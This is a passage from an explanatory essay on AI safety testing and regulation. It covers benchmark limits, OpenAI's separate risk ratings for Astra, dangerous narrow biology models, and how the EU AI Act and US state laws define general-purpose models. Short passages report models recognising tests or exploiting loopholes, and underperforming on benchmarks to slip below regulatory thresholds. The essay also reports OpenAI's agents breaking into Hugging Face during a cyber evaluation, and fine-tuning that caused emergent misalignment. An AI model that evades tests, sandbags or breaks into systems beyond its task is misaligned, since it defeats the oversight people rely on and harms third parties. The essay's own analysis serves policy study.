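F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that labels every record unsafe would get an F1 score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested. It could therefore rank above models on a safety leaderboard that can distinguish safe records from unsafe ones.

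Wang and colleagues were also misled by a small sample at first. Among seven models, those better at recognising safe records seemed to be worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 when the sample grew to 18 models. A quarter of random seven-model samples from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, either positive or negative.

A score on one safety test can't replace results from others, just as a good average in law and mathematics doesn't show that a model will refuse to help a thief. Tendencies can still spread between subjects, as in emergent misalignment, so bad behaviour in one test is a reason to look for it elsewhere. Good behaviour in one test is weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere, because it may have trained on similar cases.

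### One model, several risk levels

Leading developers already assess dangerous abilities separately, and the results for a single model can be uneven. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical for cybersecurity and at High for biology and chemistry, but below High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not new ones, and judges that the model hasn't reached the threshold for automating AI research.

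Different risk levels in cybersecurity and biology don't by themselves prove that a model's abilities are uneven, because the requirements for each level differ between the two fields. In OpenAI's scheme, a model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In biology, it counts as High if it can give novices meaningful help with known threats, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a new threat or do all the work without people. Nobody knows how to compare these requirements on a common scale.

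A better comparison is between Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same tests. OpenAI reports the following results.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in software that isolates or filters other programs | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real products (run by Irregular) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Working out how a program functions without its source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
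| Predicting how well variants of a gene-therapy virus assemble (rank correlation) | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Predicting the effects of changes to a human protein (R²) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Designing DNA that binds to chosen proteins (wins against a specialist program) | 13.7% | 11.3% |

Astra improved greatly at attacking software but hardly at all at biological design. If a single ability determined performance on every task, both should have improved. The difference may come from the training, since developers give models a lot of practice at code, or from the tasks, since the biology tests require predictions from measurements that text describes poorly. Either way, an assessor who saw only the cyber results would have badly overestimated Astra's progress in biological design, and one who saw only the biology results would not have known that Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's highest cyber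 level.

In a single generation, cyber also rose from High, OpenAI's rating for Sol, to Critical for Astra. Testing each area separately takes more work than relying on an average, but an average of these six results would not accurately describe either cyber or biology.

### Dangerous narrow models

The biology results also suggest that a system doesn't need to be general to be dangerous. In the DNA test, Astra lost almost nine times in ten to Ledidi, a freely available program for designing DNA sequences. The task is harmless, and the designs were scored by another prediction program rather than tested in a laboratory. But if a small specialist can beat a leading general-purpose model at one kind of biological design, a specialist could also become capable of a harmful kind before general-purpose models do.

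Biological design models learn from the sequences or structures of proteins, DNA or whole genomes. Researchers use them to look for better medicines and vaccines. A model that predicts which changes make a protein work better can, in principle, also help someone with a harmful goal.

In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small drug-discovery company reported reversing one goal of their molecule-design software so that it selected for toxicity instead of against it. Within six hours, it had proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. The team made none of them, and producing a weapon would take much more than a list of candidates. But an assessment of the software for its intended use, finding safe drugs, would have had no reason to consider its use for designing toxic molecules.

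A narrow system with a dangerous ability needs the kind of assessment developers give to general-purpose models, but only in its own field. This makes the work easier, since nobody has to test a protein model for hacking ability. Breadth and training compute are poor guides to which narrow systems need attention, because a dangerous one can be small and score zero on every general benchmark.

General-purpose models can make such specialist tools easier to use. In another of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra could run models from three families of biological design tools, but it still scored below the warning level on that task. Assessors should still test general models and specialist tools together, because separate tests would not show any help the general model gives a person in choosing a tool, preparing its input and interpreting its output.

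### Should controls apply to models or to their use?

The limits of testing have led to a dispute about where oversight belongs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning benchmark results alone can't reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. It also finds that testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise tests or exploit loopholes in them, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Developers often can't predict which abilities a new model will have. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, and its findings could justify either improving tests or relying on them less.

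Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that defences against misuse should sit mainly outside the model. They compare making a model that can't be misused to making a computer that can't be used for bad things. One of their examples is a phishing email, which tricks people into opening a harmful link. The text may look like ordinary marketing, and the harm lies in the web page behind the link. A model asked to write the email may have no information about that page, while an email filter can check it.

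Generality makes this argument stronger, because a developer can't list every use of a general-purpose model. A bank knows the ways money can leave an account, and its fraud checks work whichever model the thief used, if any. Similarly, a company that makes DNA to order can screen the sequences customers request, whether they came from a chatbot, a specialist design program or a person.

Cullen O'Keefe, in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it, and that a blanket rule for either is unhelpful. This seems right, because defences outside the model have their own gaps. An email filter protects against kinds of attack that its makers already understand, but a model that finds unknown flaws in many well-protected systems may produce attacks that no filter recognises.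 A developer that publishes a model's weights can also no longer monitor users or close their accounts, so removing dangerous skills or knowledge before publication becomes one of the few controls left.

Controls on use can also come too late. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) criticises proposals that treat advanced AI like an ordinary product. A product-style check before sale can come after a model has already done damage during its developer's tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI then tightened its controls on training and evaluation, and its rules required safeguards for Astra even inside the company.

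OpenAI's safeguards for Astra operate both in the model and outside it. OpenAI trained the model to refuse certain requests, but it also recognised that a user can split an attack into steps that each look acceptable and spread them over several sessions or accounts. No single answer reveals such an attack, so the company monitors activity across whole operations and gives fuller cyber access only to users it trusts. These are the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor argue for.

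Tests of the model helped OpenAI decide how strict those controls should be. During the tests, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system. OpenAI had it write reports and patches, and sent the findings to the software's maintainers.

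## How do laws separate general-purpose models from narrow ones?

OpenAI chose its own tests and safeguards for Astra, but legislators have to write rules for every developer in advance. If those rules apply only to general-purpose models, legislators also need a way to identify such models. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains one of the most detailed attempts to do this.

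### The EU's definition

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a model as general-purpose if it "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of other systems. The definition applies however the developer sells the model, but excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

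The Act defines general-purpose models by breadth, so a model can qualify whether its skills use the same parts of the network or separate ones. But the Act distinguishes between a model and a system, which matters for collections of tools. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Act never defines "AI model", and that developers typically build a system by combining one or more models. The engineer's text box would probably count as a system containing three narrow models. The rules for general-purpose models wouldn't apply to it, although it might give a user much the same breadth.

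The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose and guide its interpretation, add some detail:

- Recital 97 bases the definition on what a model can do, in particular its generality and its ability to perform many distinct tasks.
- Recital 98 treats a model as general if it has at least a billion weights and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, which includes predicting the next token of a text.
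- Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example, because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video.

Recitals 97 and 98 can conflict. A network with a billion weights, trained to predict the next move in a huge collection of chess games, would fit recital 98 but could only play chess.

### The Commission's test

The definition doesn't tell a company how to check its own model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler test. The Commission thought it infeasible to list the tasks a general-purpose model must do, so it chose two indicators that a company can check easily. A model should normally count as general-purpose if

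- its training compute is greater than 10²³ FLOP, and
- it can generate language (as text or speech), or generate images or video from text.

According to the Commission, 10²³ FLOP is typical for a model with a billion weights trained on a large amount of data. At roughly six operations per weight per token, such a model would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, and a model with 10 billion weights after about 1.7 trillion. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the Commission had first proposed 10²² FLOP. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the smaller models among its examples, which academics and non-profits had trained for research, didn't represent what the Act should cover. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that when the guidelines came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models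 above the new threshold and another 126 that might be.

The two indicators complement each other. The ability to generate language lets people pose many tasks, and a large amount of training makes it more likely that the model does them well. Neither indicator guarantees breadth, so the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. Their examples include these:

| What the model was trained on or for | Training compute (FLOP) | Right kind of output? | General-purpose? |
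|---|---|---|---|
| A broad range of text | 10²⁴ | Yes | Probably |
| Text, but it does few tasks competently | 10²² | Yes | No |
| Transcribing speech | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Generating music from prompts and lyrics | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Playing chess or video games | 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Modelling the weather | 10²⁴ | No | No |

The chess model is an easy case because it neither produces the required output nor performs a broad range of tasks. The transcription model outputs text and has ten times the necessary compute, but it doesn't count because it does only one kind of task. The Commission gives no example of a model that falls below the compute threshold but still counts as general-purpose. That exception will matter more if small models continue to improve.

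The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the European Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### The line for systemic risk

The EU AI Act requires every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. Companies must also document the model for regulators and for businesses that build on it, although some open-source models are exempt. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", including safety evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity.

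A model belongs in this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP falls below that threshold, but training it on twice as many tokens would put it above.

A developer that expects a model to exceed the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold has to notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. It can't base this argument on planned safeguards, because the Commission considers that the risk still exists and needs managing. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

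France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, and experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). By April 2026, tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, but the Commission hadn't committed to changing it, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

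Raising the threshold fits the Act's definition, because the most advanced models of 2023 are no longer advanced. But a threshold that follows the leading models measures how a model compares with others, not how dangerous it is. A model that can help a novice make a known biological weapon can still do so after ten other models have overtaken it.

### When a modified model counts as a new one

Companies often fine-tune models that others have trained. Under the guidelines, a company that does this takes on a developer's duties if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, which is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications met this test in 2025.

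Emergent misalignment suggests that a modification far below the one-third threshold can change a model significantly. Betley and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour on many subjects by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. If each example had 500 tokens, the full set would have 3 million. Fine-tuning on each example once would use less than a millionth of the compute originally used to train a model on 10 trillion tokens. The one-third test spares thousands of small companies much paperwork, but it is a poor way to detect changes in behaviour.

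The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published six studies by outside experts in October 2025. One of them proposes judging modified models by changes in their behaviour instead.

### Enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their market access, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Amendments in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but didn't suspend or defer those for general-purpose models (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

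The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. It adds that requests about transparency and copyright went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data.

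In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including how much compute developers say they used.

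### Measuring breadth directly

The Commission has said it may take benchmarks into account in future. In one of the six studies for the Joint Research Centre, Burden and colleagues propose a way to do this. José Hernández-Orallo, who co-wrote the study, had earlier proposed the generality metric based on spread.

They started from a list of 14 mental abilities and chose four that they thought most relevant:

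- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

They left out physical skills, so a model can qualify without being able to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Scoring relies on demand levels, which are ratings of how much of each ability a question requires. A language model assigns these levels by following written rubrics. For example, finding one clause in a very long lease and applying it might be rated level 4 for attention and search but only level 2 for logical reasoning. The test set contains more than 16,000 questions rated this way.

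A model's score for an ability is the demand level at which it answers half the questions correctly. When evaluators measure reasoning at level 2, they leave out questions that demand more than level 2 of any other ability. They would therefore exclude the lease question, because a model that failed it might have reasoned well but never found the clause.

Burden and colleagues also want to tie the levels to human performance, so that about one person in 10ˡ can answer a question at level l, or one in 1,000 at level 3. Confirming level 5 directly would take around 100,000 people, so they suggest testing people on easier questions and extrapolating.

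The evaluator then has to combine the four scores into one. Burden and colleagues consider three averages. For scores a, b, c and d, these are

arithmetic mean = (a + b + c + d) / 4

geometric mean = (a · b · c · d)^(1/4)

harmonic mean = 4 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

Suppose model X is excellent in two areas, mediocre in one and very poor in another, while model Y is moderately good at everything. On a scale from 0 to 1, they get:

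| Model | Scores | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.95, 0.95, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Y | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

X ranks as more general than Y by the arithmetic mean but less general by the other two means. If the law set the threshold at 0.5, Y would qualify as general-purpose by all three means, but X would qualify only by the arithmetic mean. The harmonic mean lowers X's result the most because X's worst score contributes 10 of the 14.1 in the denominator.

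The right average depends on the law's purpose. A harmonic mean suits a regulator who wants to know whether a model is good at everything, but it would let a developer escape the rules by damaging one ability. If X's lowest score fell from 0.1 to 0.01, its harmonic mean would drop to 0.04, even though its two excellent abilities would be as useful to an attacker as before.

For the 15 language models that Burden and colleagues examined, the threshold mattered far more than the choice of average. By their published averages, eight models would qualify at a threshold of 3.5, four at 4.0 and only one at 4.5. At each threshold, the same models qualify whichever mean is used, because most of the 15 had fairly even scores.

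Some of the results are odd. Burden and colleagues suggest that a threshold of about 4.0 matches what people intuitively regard as general-purpose, and they give GPT-4o as an example, but its arithmetic mean is only 3.90. Llama 3.1 405B scores 3.73. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives roughly

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At a threshold of 4.0, a model that the Act presumes to have systemic risk wouldn't even count as general-purpose. A 14-billion-weight model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the output of a stronger reasoning model would qualify, with a score of 4.13. Burden and colleagues leave the final threshold to the authorities.

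### Measuring the most advanced models

A second study for the Joint Research Centre, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), addresses the threshold for systemic risk. It combines scores from four benchmarks using the first principal component of results from more than 30 models. An evaluator writes each result as a fraction from 0 to 1, multiplies it by the benchmark's weight, adds up the four products and subtracts 5.25. The table shows this calculation for an invented model.

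| Benchmark | Weight | Model's result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.27 | 45% | 1.47 |
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 70% | 1.82 |
| MATH level 5 | 2.30 | 50% | 1.15 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 90% | 1.78 |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and level 5 is the hardest part of MATH. As an illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues set the threshold at GPT-4o's score of 0.99.

The invented model's products add up to 6.22, so its score is 0.97, just below the line. One more percentage point on MMLU-Pro would add 0.026 and put it above. Any sharp threshold lets small changes alter a model's classification, but here a developer could get the model back below the line by having it answer a few questions badly.

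Hobbhahn and colleagues expect concern for their reputations to discourage developers from deliberately getting low scores, because customers also look at benchmark results. They would specify exactly how to run each test, and if the regulator got a much better result with the same methods, the regulator's result would count. To save money, developers would run MMLU-Pro first, and a model that scored below 65% wouldn't need the other tests.

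The benchmarks, the reference model and the thresholds would need updating every six months, because models soon reach the maximum score on a test. In 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues already thought HumanEval might no longer separate the leading models.

Their score measures general capability, so it can miss a specific danger. They caution that coding benchmarks wouldn't effectively assess biological capabilities. Astra, for example, made large gains at attacking software but small gains at biological design. A single general score can help decide which models need close examination, but it can't predict what the examination will find.

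### American definitions

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses a definition similar to the EU's. It defines a "foundation model" as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

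New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version covered any AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and any model distilled from one of these if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's and added the same $500 million revenue threshold. The law takes effect in January 2027.

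| Law | Must the model be general? | Compute thresholds (FLOP) | Limit by money |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with guidelines | Yes, judged by what it can do | 10²³ for general-purpose, 10²⁵ for systemic risk | None |
| California SB 53 | Yes, judged by data, design and adaptability | 10²⁶ | $500 million revenue for the heaviest duties |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | No | 10²⁶, or distilled from such a model | $100 million compute cost, or $5 million for distillation |

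These differences could determine whether a law covers an unusual model. If a company spent $150 million and used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a network that only played chess, the original New York bill would have covered it, but the California and EU definitions wouldn't. If a company trained a model for one purpose and later discovered that it did many others well, the EU definition would include it, but California's might not, because nobody had designed it for generality.

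### What compute thresholds miss

The Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. Developers keep finding ways to get better models from the same compute. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that capability also depends greatly on the quality of the training data, which a compute figure doesn't include. The figure also leaves out tools and the harness, which can change what a model achieves without further training.

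The main argument for compute thresholds is practical. A developer must plan its compute before a large training run, so it can tell a regulator in advance that a model will cross the threshold. Benchmark scores are available only once there is a model to test, and a developer can deliberately lower them. Compute thresholds therefore work best as a first filter for identifying models worth examining, and are much less suitable for deciding whether a model is dangerous.

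A more serious gap is that the rules for general-purpose models don't cover hazardous narrow models, such as some tools for biological design. ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, ten times the EU's threshold for general-purpose models. But the rules don't apply to it, because it generates proteins rather than language and its tasks are narrow. A future protein model could be far more dangerous and still not be covered.

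One reply is that a law on general-purpose models doesn't have to cover every hazard, because other rules can cover biological tools. Legislators can also set a separate threshold for a narrow field. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. This lower threshold would have included ESM3, but like any compute threshold, it can miss small models that are hazardous.

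### Regulating uses or developers

The AI Act regulates many narrow systems by their use. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement among the high-risk areas. The Act also bans some uses outright, however general the underlying model is. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that from 2 December 2026, nobody may sell or use AI systems in the EU that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

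Rules about how a model is used are harder to apply before anyone knows its uses. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a model with systemic risk to a powerful jet engine that could go into civilian or military machines. Rules about use also do little to stop criminals, who won't apply for approval, or to prevent harm during a developer's own tests, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

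Another option is to regulate developers. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed rules for companies above a certain size, measured for example by their spending on AI research. The rules would cover a company's security, its internal use of models and all its products, without anyone having to decide whether each model was general-purpose. SB 53 combines the two approaches by basing its heaviest duties on both a model's compute and its developer's revenue. But a test based on spending would almost certainly have missed the small drug-discovery company where Urbina and colleagues used software to generate toxic molecules.

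### Aguirre's proposal

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, thinks generality is only one part of the danger. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes the strictest controls for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A protein-folding program is highly intelligent in its field but has little autonomy or generality. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a chatbot that only answers questions is general but has little autonomy. An agent that can run a company's office, write its software and negotiate its contracts may have all three.

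Aguirre would require little or nothing of systems weak in all three properties. Developers of systems strong in two would have to register before training and, before release, present a safety case, which is an evidence-backed argument that the risk is below an agreed limit. Developers of systems strong in all three would need approval before training and would face strict liability, so they could owe damages even if they had not been careless.

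This approach has the advantage of leaving most narrow tools alone, including very capable ones. It also accounts for the greater danger of a general-purpose model that can act for long periods without a person checking its work. But a hazardous biological design tool might be strong only in intelligence, so it could face light controls unless regulators also considered its use.

Aguirre's categories are also difficult to enforce. Regulators would have to measure three properties, and experts already disagree about how to measure one of them. Autonomy depends partly on the harness, so a user could turn a permitted chatbot into an agent by adding tools and a program that keeps prompting it. If Gwern's economic argument is right, many companies would want to do this.

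Aguirre therefore adds a limit that doesn't require anyone to judge these properties. He would prohibit models trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, and systems that run at more than 10²⁰ operations per second, until an international agreement lifted the cap. This makes his proposal easier to enforce, but it again relies on compute, which is a weak indicator of what a system can do with the tools its users give it.
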